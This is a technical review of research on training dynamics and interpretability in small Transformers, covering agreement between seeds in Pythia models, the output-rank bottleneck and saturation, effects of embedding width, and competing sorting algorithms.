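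Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that warm-up may have affected the results. Warm-up probably doesn't explain the early peak in agreement, which occurs as the models learn word frequencies, both in Pythia and in Chang and colleagues' models. Chang and colleagues' models reached this stage after about 33 million tokens, while Pythia took about 540 million. To find out how much the later phases depend on the learning rate, researchers would need to train several seeds with different warm-up lengths, and some with a constant learning rate.

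Fehlauer and colleagues also suggest that induction heads may help stabilise training. To track in-context learning, they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it has the previous 400 tokens rather than 50. This improvement began to grow at about the step where reconvergence started. Induction heads could plausibly make runs more alike because they copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, which gives the same prediction in every run.

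The evidence that induction heads make runs reconverge is only a coincidence in timing, and several other things happen at about the same point. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues in which various circuits, including induction heads, appeared in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000 regardless of size. If the smallest models also form induction heads, these heads aren't enough to make runs reconverge. One could test the idea directly by ablating the induction heads in late checkpoints and measuring whether the runs move apart. One could also check whether the late rise in agreement is concentrated on repeated text, where induction heads should help most.

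### Why KL and kappa peak at different steps

The runs agree most at about step 256 as measured by KL divergence. Their benchmark answers, compared using kappa, agree most at about step 1,000, when the probabilities are already diverging quickly. The checkpoints are too sparse to locate either peak exactly, and the two studies used different text. Even without these limitations, the peaks needn't coincide, because KL divergence compares probabilities, while kappa depends only on which answer ranks first.

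Kappa can keep rising after KL agreement has started to fall, as long as the gaps between the answers' probabilities grow faster than the differences between runs. Suppose two runs each assign probabilities to two answers. Early on, the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495 in one run, and 0.495 and 0.505 in the other. The runs have different top answers even though the KL divergence is only 0.0002. Later, the first answer's probability is 0.9 in one run and 0.6 in the other, so the top answers match, but the divergence has risen to 0.23.

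The measures also differ late in training, when KL agreement slowly improves in the larger models but kappa stays at about 0.5. Two runs' probabilities can move closer together without changing which answer is most likely. Ordinary text also contains many easy predictions, such as the end of a half-written word, and runs can come to agree on these without agreeing more often on science questions.

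### Grammatical judgements and MultiBERT

Fehlauer and colleagues checked whether the phases also appear on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. They converted each model's probabilities for the two sentences into shares that add up to one, then computed the KL divergence between runs. For example, if one run gives the grammatical sentence a share of 0.75 and another gives it 0.6, the divergence is 0.05. The results broadly followed the same four phases, so the pattern isn't limited to one small sample of text. But the runs and the learning-rate schedule were the same, so warm-up could still have had an effect.

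The second check used the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different seeds. BERT models predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. The public checkpoints skip from step 0 to step 20,000, so they can't show the first two phases. The later phases looked similar, with a sharp drop in agreement followed by a slow recovery. Warm-up in these models ended at step 10,000, long before the recovery, although the learning rate was still declining as agreement recovered.

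The internal vectors of the MultiBERTs showed no matching recovery. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) trained linear probes for nine language tasks and compared the subspaces the probes used in different runs. The angles between seeds stayed above 80 degrees throughout training, while models that started from the same weights but trained on slightly different data had angles of about 60 degrees. The wide angles between seeds show that the runs' predictions could grow more alike without their internal axes lining up. Because each run has its own axes, the runs may still have stored the same information.

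## What does a larger embedding change?

The predictions of the smallest PolyPythias didn't grow more alike late in training, and one possible reason is that these models' internal vectors have few dimensions. Widening the embedding makes directions in the residual stream overlap less and lets the output scores vary in more independent ways. Both effects are easy to prove, but it is much harder to show that either explains how trained models behave.

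### Interference between directions

Suppose a model stores "the previous token was cat" as a direction in the residual stream, and a later head reads it by taking a dot product with that direction. The head also picks up a little of any other stored feature whose direction isn't at right angles to this one.

As a baseline for this overlap, two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a typical (root-mean-square) cosine of 1/√d, which is 0.18 at d = 32 and 0.09 at d = 128. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

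Interference from overlapping features accumulates. If eight other features are present at full strength in random directions, their combined interference at embedding width d is about √(8/d), compared with a signal of 1. That is 0.5 at d = 32 and 0.25 at d = 128, so halving the interference takes four times the width and about 16 times the parameters in each layer.

Training doesn't leave the directions random. It can place up to d of them at right angles, which is enough for many toy tasks. With more than d directions, some overlap is unavoidable. For N directions, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is at least

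√((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

With 50,000 directions and d = 128, the smallest possible root-mean-square overlap is 0.088, almost exactly the value for random directions. Training therefore can't reduce the average overlap by much, but it can arrange the directions so that the largest overlaps are between features that rarely occur together.

### The rank limit on output scores

Let H be a matrix whose rows are a model's final vectors h in many contexts, and let W be its output (unembedding) matrix, with one row per token. All the scores are then

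L = HWᵀ.

Each row of L is a weighted sum of the same d lists of scores, one for each column of W. The rank of L, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is therefore at most d. For example, a model with d = 128 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens builds every prediction by mixing the same 128 lists of 50,000 scores.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the embedding size d is too small, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however well it is trained. This happens when d is less than rank(A) − 1, where A is the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context. The 1 appears because adding a constant to all the scores in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so the matrix of log-probabilities can have a rank one higher than the matrix of scores.

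Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, even with this limit, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the right probability, to any precision, with a vocabulary of any size. If the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, any token can at least be ranked first, by pointing h at it. But its neighbours on the circle will then come second and third in every context. The vectors would also have to be extremely long. With 50,000 tokens, a logit lead of 5 over the nearest neighbour requires the lengths of h and the token's vector to multiply to about 600 million.

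The limit matters mainly in language models. It hardly matters in most toy tasks, because a model with seven possible outputs, for example, needs at most seven dimensions for its scores.

### Does the rank limit cause saturation?

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured saturation, the decline in small models' performance late in training, in the original Pythia suite. From the 160-million-parameter model's best checkpoint to its last, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6 to 73.4 per cent, and perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 24.6 to 32.9.

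Godey and colleagues linked this decline to the rank limit. They froze several large pretrained models and trained new output matrices of restricted rank on the models' final vectors. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. The Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters have widths between 128 and 768, all below this threshold. In the smaller models, the singular values of the output matrix also grew more even during training, until one abruptly became much larger than the rest at roughly the time performance fell.

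However, the rank limit can't explain the decline by itself. It could stop a model from improving, but the 160-million-parameter model got worse after its best checkpoint, even though its width, and therefore its rank limit, stayed the same.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested the link on models outside the Pythia family. They measured the effective rank of the output matrix,

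exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k),

where p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97 per cent of the total and the others for 1 per cent each, the effective rank is only about 1.2.

Kulkarni and colleagues then trained OLMo-14M to match the 14-million-parameter Pythia, with one difference in architecture. Pythia's attention and feed-forward blocks process the same input in parallel, while in OLMo-14M the feed-forward block comes after attention. Near the end of training, Pythia's loss rose and its effective rank dropped sharply. Neither happened in OLMo-14M, although it was just as narrow. This is good evidence that a small width isn't enough to cause saturation. The researchers suspect the parallel design, but they leave identifying the cause to future work.

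They also describe an OLMo-14M run whose effective rank fell very low without any rise in loss. This is weaker evidence, because the run processed only 8 billion tokens. Pythia reached that point at about step 4,000 of 143,000, long before its own decline, so the OLMo run may have ended too early for its loss to rise. The stronger evidence is that in their suite of 108 models, batch size and weight decay strongly affected effective rank, but neither had a consistent effect on loss. A correlation between low rank and poor performance could therefore come from the training settings.

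The internal layers of narrow models also take longer to settle. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used CKA to compare each layer's outputs during training with its final outputs. A fifth of the way through training, the CKA similarity for feed-forward blocks was 0.8 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but about 0.5 in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. Layers with a higher effective rank tended to settle sooner, though Diehl Martinez and colleagues call this link purely correlational. The learning rate is an obvious alternative explanation, since the 70-million-parameter model's peak rate was about six times that of the largest model tested.

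### The rank limit during training

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer harms a model more by slowing its learning than by restricting what it can express. At each position, the training signal starts as a list of V corrections, one for each token in the vocabulary. Wᵀ compresses this list to d numbers before it reaches the earlier layers. In five families of language models, 95 to 99 per cent of the signal's length lay in directions that this step sets to zero.

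If the lost part has 98 per cent of the original length, the surviving part still has 20 per cent, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. A random d-dimensional subspace would preserve about √(d/V) of the length, or 12 per cent for d = 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257. The lost part consists of changes to the scores that no change in h could produce while W stays fixed, so it reflects the same rank limit at each training step.

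In a more informative, controlled experiment, they trained eight models with the same six-layer, 4,096-wide body and varied only the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. Loss fell with every increase in rank. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the data. The average benchmark scores of the two highest-rank models differed by only 0.55 points, which could easily be variation between seeds. But the trend in loss shows that output rank matters even when the rest of the model is equally wide.

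To separate slow learning from limited expressiveness, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A model with d = 576 can represent this language for any vocabulary size. With 131,072 symbols, however, it did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. Compression of the training signal may explain this, but the model also saw each symbol only about 300 times, compared with about 40,000 times when the same 41 million training tokens were divided among 1,024 symbols.

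*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes adding a second prediction pathway to reduce both problems, limited expressiveness and the compressed training signal.

### 475 sorting agents

On a small enough task, we can ask whether a larger embedding still changes how a model works once it no longer improves accuracy. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small Transformers to sort, with embedding sizes from 2 to 128 and several seeds. Each model had a single attention head and no feed-forward block. Given a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, it output two neighbouring numbers to swap. For example, it could sort 3 1 2 by swapping 3 and 1, then 3 and 2.

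The models learned by reinforcement learning, trying swaps and receiving rewards instead of being shown the right answers. A swap that completed the sort earned a reward of 1, and every other swap incurred a penalty of 0.001. Bhalla and colleagues call the trained models agents. They measured an agent's accuracy as the share of all possible orderings for which it chose a correct swap.

Accuracy stopped improving at a small embedding size. For lists of six, the agents trained longest were already close to 100 per cent accuracy at an embedding size of about 6. For the same lists, 99.2 per cent of agents with an embedding size above 16 had perfect accuracy, compared with only 37.4 per cent for lists of eight.

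The agents' attention scores kept changing beyond that point. Bhalla and colleagues looked at the last row of the table of scores before softmax, which contains one value for each number in the list. They measured the percentage of pairs in which the larger number had the higher value. Chance gives 50 per cent. This order score rose until an embedding size of about 30, then levelled off at 87 per cent for lists of six and 78 per cent for accurate agents on lists of eight. Inaccurate agents on lists of eight averaged 57 per cent.

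Accurate agents also usually swapped the two neighbours whose values in this row were furthest apart. The table compares how often they did this with how often an agent would do it if the values were in perfect order and it picked at random from the correct swaps.

| | Lists of six | Lists of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible orderings | 720 | 40,320 |
| Chosen swap had the largest gap | 76.2% | 76.8% |
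| Random correct swap | 45% | 31% |
| Chosen swap had one of the two largest gaps | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Random correct swap | 82% | 61% |

The agents clearly favour large gaps, although for lists of six the 94 per cent match is less impressive than it looks. The match also improved as the embedding size increased, up to about 30.

### Does a low order score mean a worse solution?

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that larger embeddings produce more faithful and robust internal representations. But the order score tests for only one hypothesised mechanism, so an agent that sorts in a different way would get a low score even if it never made a mistake. In other toy models, width affects which of two sorting algorithms a run learns, and whether it learns the Clock or the Pizza method of modular addition.

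The perfectly accurate agents give a reason to be cautious about the order score. Their order score of 87 per cent means that about two of the 15 pairs in a list of six are in the wrong order on average. Yet a perfectly accurate agent has to compare even neighbouring numbers correctly, because a list such as 1 2 4 3 5 6 has only one correct swap. It must therefore be using information that the order score misses. The score would also be zero for an agent whose values were in exactly the reverse order, although those values contain the same information.

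Interference between number and position information could explain why the score rises with width. Each value in the row depends on a number's position in the list as well as on the number itself. If the directions for numbers and positions overlap, the same number gets different values in different places. A later layer could correct for this, so the raw values would look disordered while the agent still chose correctly. Wider agents have more room to keep the two kinds of information apart. Subtracting the average effect of each position before computing the score would test this explanation.

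The narrowest agents make more mistakes, which is some evidence that they really are worse. But Bhalla and colleagues' explanation for these mistakes doesn't fit the task. They describe a "local greedy trap", in which an agent swaps the most obviously wrong neighbours and misses a larger problem. When only neighbours can be swapped, swapping any two that are out of order removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair, so it is always a step on a shortest route to the sorted list.

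Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that has little to do with embedding size. An agent could make at most 1,000 swaps per attempt, and earned the main reward only if it finished sorting. Eight numbers have 40,320 possible orderings, so an untrained agent can visit at most 2.5 per cent of them in one attempt and may rarely earn that reward. This probably explains much of the gap between list lengths. Increasing training from 2 million to 10 million steps raised average accuracy on lists of eight from 74.3 to 90.7 per cent. Agents trained on correct swaps would not need to find the reward by exploring, and might show a different relationship between embedding size and the order score.

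### A task where wider wasn't reliably better

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, found that width had a much less regular effect. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells that all update at once. In their version, a cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. That makes 18 possible situations and 262,144 possible rules, including Conway's Game of Life.

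Each model received eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid and predicted the next eight. The test used rules that did not appear in training, so the model had to infer each rule from the frames it received. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for each seed.

| Width | Layers | Parameters | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
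| 64 | 2 | 0.17 million | 17.9 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.92 million | 92.6 | 76.5 | 87.8 |
| 192 | 6 | 2.87 million | 49.0 | 4.1 | 58.9 |
| 256 | 8 | 6.58 million | 4.1 | 84.8 | 69.3 |

A width of 128 did best on average, with 86 per cent accuracy, although Guo and Liu had predicted that accuracy would rise steadily with width. One run at each of the two largest widths, 192 and 256, stayed at 4.1 per cent, the score a model gets if it ignores the observed frames. Without those runs, the averages are 54 per cent at 192 and 77 per cent at 256, still below the average at 128. Three seeds are too few to rank the widths precisely, but enough to show that adding width didn't reliably help.

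The runs that escaped the plateau did so within 18,000 steps. The stuck run at a width of 256 stayed stuck when trained for 200,000 steps instead of 40,000. Seed 43 at the same width escaped in the shorter run but got stuck in the longer one, so the seed alone didn't determine the outcome. The learning-rate schedule may explain the difference, because the rate falls more slowly in a longer run. Width also affects the chance of success on other toy tasks.

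A small change to the input helped far more than any increase in width. When Guo and Liu gave each token its cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood from the previous frame, the 64-wide model's average rose from 25.8 to 99.9 per cent, with only 704 extra parameters. The narrow model had enough capacity for the task once the relevant information was in one place.

### What else changes with width

The wider models in this experiment were also deeper. Guo and Liu varied width and depth separately in a small follow-up, training each design with one seed and testing it on new patterns from rules used in training. At a width of 64, going from two layers to six raised the score from 21 to 66 per cent. At a width of 192, the same change raised it only from 46 to 51 per cent. Tripling the width therefore helped the two-layer model but hurt the six-layer one. These single runs are very weak evidence, because scores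 on the same test ranged from 5 to 62 per cent across the three seeds of the 192-wide, six-layer model.

Even at a fixed depth, a wider model has more parameters and larger or more numerous attention heads. In the sorting agents, the queries and keys were as long as the embedding, so the order score could have improved because of a more flexible attention head, a wider residual stream, or both.

The best learning rate changes too. Adam, the usual method for updating weights, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A unit in a wider layer adds up the effects of more of these changes. If most of them push the unit's output in the same direction, doubling the width doubles the change in output, and halving the learning rate would cancel that increase. In the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, smaller models did better at higher learning rates and larger models at lower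 ones.

A comparison that uses one learning rate for every width may therefore test which width suits that rate. Guo and Liu used 0.001 throughout. They also tried half that rate on the stuck 256-wide run, which didn't help, but matching the conditions of the 64-wide model could require a quarter of the original rate. Tuning the rate separately for each width is usually fairer, although the runs then differ in learning rate as well as width.

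The PolyPythias have some of the same problems. Van der Wal and colleagues kept the original Pythia settings for each size. EleutherAI, the research group that created Pythia, lists these settings in its model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*.

| Parameters | Excluding embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads | Peak learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | 4 | 0.001 |
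| 31 million | 4.7 million | 6 | 256 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 70 million | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 160 million | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.0006 |
| 410 million | 302.3 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.0003 |

Only the three smallest sizes come close to differing in width alone. They have the same depth, learning rate and batch size, but the number of heads doubles between the first and second, and the size of each head doubles between the second and third. Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement between seeds differs among these three sizes. Depth can't explain this, but the 16-fold increase in parameters outside the embeddings could, as could a learning rate that suits one width better than another.

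The late drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. It occurred at every size except 410 million parameters. That size is the only one wider than 1,000, which fits the rank explanation, but it is also the deepest and has the lowest learning rate. One test would be to train the 410-million-parameter design with its output matrix restricted to a rank of 512. If accuracy then fell late in training across several seeds, the output rank would be the likely cause, because the depth, learning rate and residual stream width would be unchanged.

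## Can two models with perfect accuracy use different algorithms?

Two models can sort every test list correctly and still do it in different ways. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer Transformers on a sorting task that a single layer can solve. Some of the models relied on the second attention layer and others didn't. Both kinds sorted lists of the training length perfectly, but only the models that used both layers could sort much longer lists.

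The input is a list of K different whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, followed by a separator, and the model outputs them in increasing order. Most models trained on lists of 16. Each layer had one attention head and a feed-forward block. The design omitted position encodings because a model that depends on absolute positions fails on positions that weren't in its training data. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

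Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained model and tested it again. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in some models and fell to about zero in nearly all the others. Removing the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in every model. The researchers call the models that don't need the second attention layer *single-stage* and the ones that do *two-stage*.

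The scoring makes this split look cleaner than it is. A list counts as correct only if every number is right, so a damaged model that still got 80 per cent of its predictions right would sort fewer than 3 per cent of 16-number lists correctly. Two-stage models keep some of their ability without the second attention layer, and what they can still do helps explain how they work.

### The single-stage solution

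Suppose the list contains 12, 40, 48, 55 and 93, and the model has just written 40. In a single-stage model, the first attention head gives most of its weight to 48 and some to 55 and 93. It adds the weighted mixture of their value vectors to the residual stream. The feed-forward blocks and the unembedding then turn this mixture into a prediction of 48.

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention selects a small set of candidates and later components choose among them. As evidence, they note that the model can still predict the right number when the head attends most strongly to a wrong one.

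An even smaller model can sort in much the same way. In an informal 2023 note, Qi and Zhong trained a one-layer model with one head and no feed-forward block to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 14. It sorted all 3,003 possible selections correctly. Its weights showed that the head attended almost entirely to numbers larger than the last one written, and more to the smaller of these. Each number the head attended to raised its own score in the output, so the smallest remaining number had the highest score.

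### The two-stage solution

In two-stage models, which attention layer the model relies on depends partly on the gap, the difference between the number just written and the next one. When the gap is small, the first attention layer is often enough. For steps with a gap of 1, most two-stage models still predicted every number correctly without the second attention layer. As the gap grows, the first head attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and numbers already written, none of which can be the answer, and the model relies more on the second attention layer.

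To test this causally, Gatmiry and colleagues took 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512, forced their attention onto a wrong number, and checked whether the models then wrote that number. In one version, they redirected the first layer's attention, but only along the path that bypasses the second attention layer. This often worked at a gap of 1, though the success rate varied widely between seeds. It worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at 20. Redirecting the second layer's attention still worked nearly every time at large gaps.

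The division isn't exact. A minority of two-stage models were less accurate even at a gap of 1 without the second attention layer. In one detailed test, the first layer handled gaps of 1 almost perfectly when the current number was above about 250, but hardly at all when it was small.

At medium gaps, the layers appear to work together. Suppose again that the model has written 40 and the next number is 48, but the first head attends mainly to 55. The first layer passes on 55 as an upper limit on the answer, so the second head needs to compare only the numbers between 40 and 55 to select 48. At typical gaps, the second head attended most to the correct number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the first.

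Gatmiry and colleagues tested the hint by fixing the current number at 250 and forcing the first head to attend to various larger numbers. The number the second head attended to most usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and rose as the forced number rose, up to about 300. When they split the first head's attention among several numbers, the second head's attention followed the smallest of them, the one useful for sorting.

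The hint didn't work this way when the forced number was very close to 250, so it can't explain success on the longest lists, where the next number is usually only a step or two away. That success more likely comes from the first layer's ability to handle small gaps.

### Why longer lists expose the difference

Longer lists contain smaller gaps, because more numbers have to fit into the same range. To find out how often two sorted neighbours differ by exactly 1, take a particular pair such as 40 and 41. Both are in the list with probability K(K − 1)/(N(N − 1)). There are N − 1 such pairs, so a list contains K(K − 1)/N gaps of 1 on average. It has K − 1 gaps in total, so the expected fraction that equal 1 is

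K/N.

With N = 256, this chance is 1 in 16 for lists of 16 and 1 in 2 for lists of 128. The same reasoning gives the chance that several gaps in a row equal 1.

| List length (N = 256) | Average gap | Gap of 1 | Two in a row | Three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 15.1 | 6.3% | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

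About 63 per cent of training lists contain at least one gap of 1, although Gatmiry and colleagues describe small gaps as rare in training. Single-stage models sort these lists correctly, so an isolated pair of close numbers can't explain their failures. Crowding is a better explanation, since three gaps of 1 in a row are about 600 times as frequent in lists of 128 numbers as in lists of 16.

Crowding is hard for a single head because softmax shares attention among all the candidates. Suppose the attention score falls by 0.2 for each step up the number line, and the remaining numbers are evenly spaced. The next number receives 95 per cent of the attention if they are 15 apart, 33 per cent if they are 2 apart, and 18 per cent if they are 1 apart. When the numbers are close together, the later components have to pick the right one out of a much more even mixture.

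The measured attention fits this account. On lists of the training length, the first head of a single-stage model gave a weight above 0.04 to about 3.6 numbers on average, compared with 1.5 for the first head of a two-stage model. On lists eight times as long, these averages rose to 8.7 and 3.1.

Length could still be the real problem, with small gaps only accompanying it. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved that if a head's scores for n items differ by at most δ, no item can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention. They measured an average δ of 5.69 in the language model Gemma 2B on a text of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that spread could give no token more than about 7 per cent of its attention.

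Tests on short lists of consecutive numbers distinguish between the two explanations. Gatmiry and colleagues tested models trained on lists of 32 numbers on a shuffled run of 32 consecutive numbers, an input with a probability of about 10⁻³⁹ in training. Two-stage models made no errors, while single-stage models got 89 per cent of the numbers right. The list was no longer than those in training, so small gaps alone can cause the failure. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, got every number right on runs of 64.

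In the earlier paper *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained Transformers to sort up to eight numbers. Their basic model sorted fewer than 10 per cent of lists of 100 correctly. It confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and its attention blurred after about eight outputs, but the paper did not connect these two problems. Hiding the numbers already written gave the model sharp attention and perfect accuracy on lists of 100.

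However, sharper attention isn't always enough. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16. Their scores had fixed errors of 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range, depending on the type of item. These errors did no harm in training, because neighbouring priorities in a set of 16 are typically about 60 thousandths apart. In a set of 4,096 they are about 0.24 thousandths apart, which is smaller than the errors. Even when Mohsenvand made the networks attend only to the top-scoring item, they were right on 36.3 per cent of sets that size.

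Models that use both layers can also fail on longer lists. With a vocabulary of 256, every two-stage model trained on lists of at least 16 numbers sorted lists up to the maximum length almost perfectly, but none trained on shorter lists did. Performance varied most among models trained on lists of four, and those whose first head attended more to the list at gaps of 1 did better (correlation 0.77). Lists of four rarely contain small gaps, so runs may have differed widely in how well they learned to handle them.

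Training on long lists has the opposite weakness, because large gaps are rare in them. Every model handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. This limit was lower for models trained on longer lists. Qi and Zhong's model shows a mild version of this weakness. Its hardest list was 0, 6, 7, …, 14, and only nine of the 3,003 possible selections contain a gap of 6.

### Steering a run by the scale of its initial weights

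Small changes to the initial weights can determine which solution almost every run learns. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128, using 100 seeds for each of several conditions. The initialisation scale in the table is the standard deviation of a layer's random starting weights.

| Layer 1 scale | Layer 2 scale | Two-stage models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
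| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

The proposed explanation is that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients, so it develops useful structure first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes anything, little error remains to train the second layer. Consistent with this, the second head of a single-stage model almost never attends to the number the model is about to output. Tracking both layers during training would test the explanation more directly.

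Other work suggests that the relative scale of layers matters. *Get rich quick* (2024) found that unequal initial scales that speed up learning in the early layers can help nonlinear networks learn useful features sooner and can shorten the delay before grokking in modular arithmetic. Musat and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries between the initial weights that lead to different induction circuits.

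Steering with the second layer's scale at 0.013 made all the models two-stage, but some did slightly worse on long lists than ordinary two-stage models. The worst of them relied more on its second layer and divided the work less clearly by gap.

Changing both scales together had a less regular effect. At very small scales each solution appeared about half the time, and at very large scales nearly every model was single-stage. In between, the more common solution varied with the scale. The 26 per cent figure therefore describes one setting and isn't a general rate for sorting models.

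### Embedding size and vocabulary size

Embedding size had an equally strong effect. For lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 256, Gatmiry and colleagues compared 70 successful runs at each of several embedding sizes from 32 to 80. The share of two-stage models fell from 100 per cent at size 32 to zero at size 80, passing 50 per cent between 60 and 62.

Their standard design, with an embedding size of 64, is very close to that point, which helps explain why the seed mattered so much. At sizes 32 or 80, a researcher could have trained models with dozens of seeds, found the same solution each time and concluded that the seed made no difference.

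A larger vocabulary made two-stage models more common. With 64 possible numbers, nearly all models were single-stage, and with 512, most were two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that models use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity. More possible numbers make neighbours harder to tell apart, while a wider embedding makes them easier to tell apart.

One hypothesis is that a wider model can sort with smaller weights. To rank 48 above 49, an attention head needs a difference between two dot products. With more dimensions, the vectors for different numbers can be closer to perpendicular, so shorter vectors can produce the same difference. Training starts from small weights, so a solution with small weights should be easier to reach.

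Part of this reasoning has a proof behind it. Veličković and colleagues showed that the spread of a head's scores is at most

2 σ_Q σ_K ‖y‖ max ‖x‖,

where σ_Q and σ_K are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, y is the vector that forms the query, and the x are the vectors that form the keys. Sharp attention therefore requires large weights or long vectors. The bound doesn't show that wider models need less of either, though. Comparing the weight norms of single-stage models at different widths would test that.

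The difference between embedding sizes could have other causes. If the initial weights had the same standard deviation at every width, a token's starting vector would be about 58 per cent longer at an embedding size of 80 than at 32, and the outcome is known to be sensitive to initial scale. The attention head also grows with the embedding, so head size could be responsible. The comparison also leaves out runs that never learned to sort. If narrow models that started towards the single-stage solution tended to fail to learn, the remaining narrow models would be mostly two-stage as a result.

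Whatever the cause, the wider models more often learned the solution that fails on long lists. By contrast, the attention scores of Bhalla and colleagues' sorting agents looked more orderly at larger embedding sizes.

### Extra heads and extra layers

The failure on long lists disappears when each layer has two heads. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer models with an embedding size of 64 and two heads per layer. All were single-stage, yet all sorted longer lists. One-layer models also succeeded with two heads but failed with one.

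A second layer is therefore one way to sort long lists, but a second head in the same layer also works. Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain how the two-head models sort them. The heads may divide the numbers between them, as in the one-layer models that Urdshals and Urdshals studied, so that each can handle small gaps more easily. Removing either head from the one-layer models destroyed most of their accuracy, so they need both.

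Models with more layers learned more kinds of solution. None of 50 four-layer models with equal initial scales could work with the first attention layer alone; some needed the first two, some the first three and some all four. When Gatmiry and colleagues halved the initial scale of every layer after the first, 14 of the 50 models needed only the first attention layer, and only those 14 failed on longer lists. The division of work by gap didn't carry over neatly to the deeper models.

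### Finding the minimum and counting out coins

On a closely related task, the single-stage models were more accurate than the two-stage models on lists longer than those used in training. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some models again used the second attention layer (two-stage) and some didn't (single-stage).

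Each solution had its own weakness. Two-stage models did badly when many numbers were close to the minimum, and single-stage models did worse with repeats. Repeats are hard because their attention adds up. If the minimum has a score of a₁, and n copies of the next number each have a score of a₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > log n.

Both kinds of difficulty become more common in longer lists, but crowding near the minimum grows faster. The next distinct value is typically about 4 above the minimum with 1,024 numbers, compared with about 240 with 16 numbers. Even with 1,024 numbers, that next value has only about 0.13 extra copies on average, so repeats add little to the margin the model needs. This supports Gatmiry and colleagues' explanation that two-stage models lose because longer lists expose their particular weakness. It is unclear why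 the second layer makes crowding harder to handle here but easier to handle in sorting.

In the third task, greedy coin counting, the model receives a set of coin values and a target, then repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits and writes what remains. With coins of 1, 10 and 25 and a target of 30, it should write 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The rule needs only one attention layer, but it doesn't always use the fewest coins. In this example, three tens would be fewer.

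The models were trained on sets of eight coins and tested on larger sets. They didn't split into two clear groups. Removing the second attention layer hurt their performance to widely varying degrees, and models that relied more on that layer tended to do better on larger sets, though the correlation was weaker than in sorting.

### Tracking shuffled objects

Models can also learn different mechanisms when only the order of the training data changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Most of their experiments started from a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

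Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers can cover 100 steps. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar method to find the right order among the rest. Li and colleagues identified these mechanisms with probes and by replacing internal vectors with ones from other inputs.

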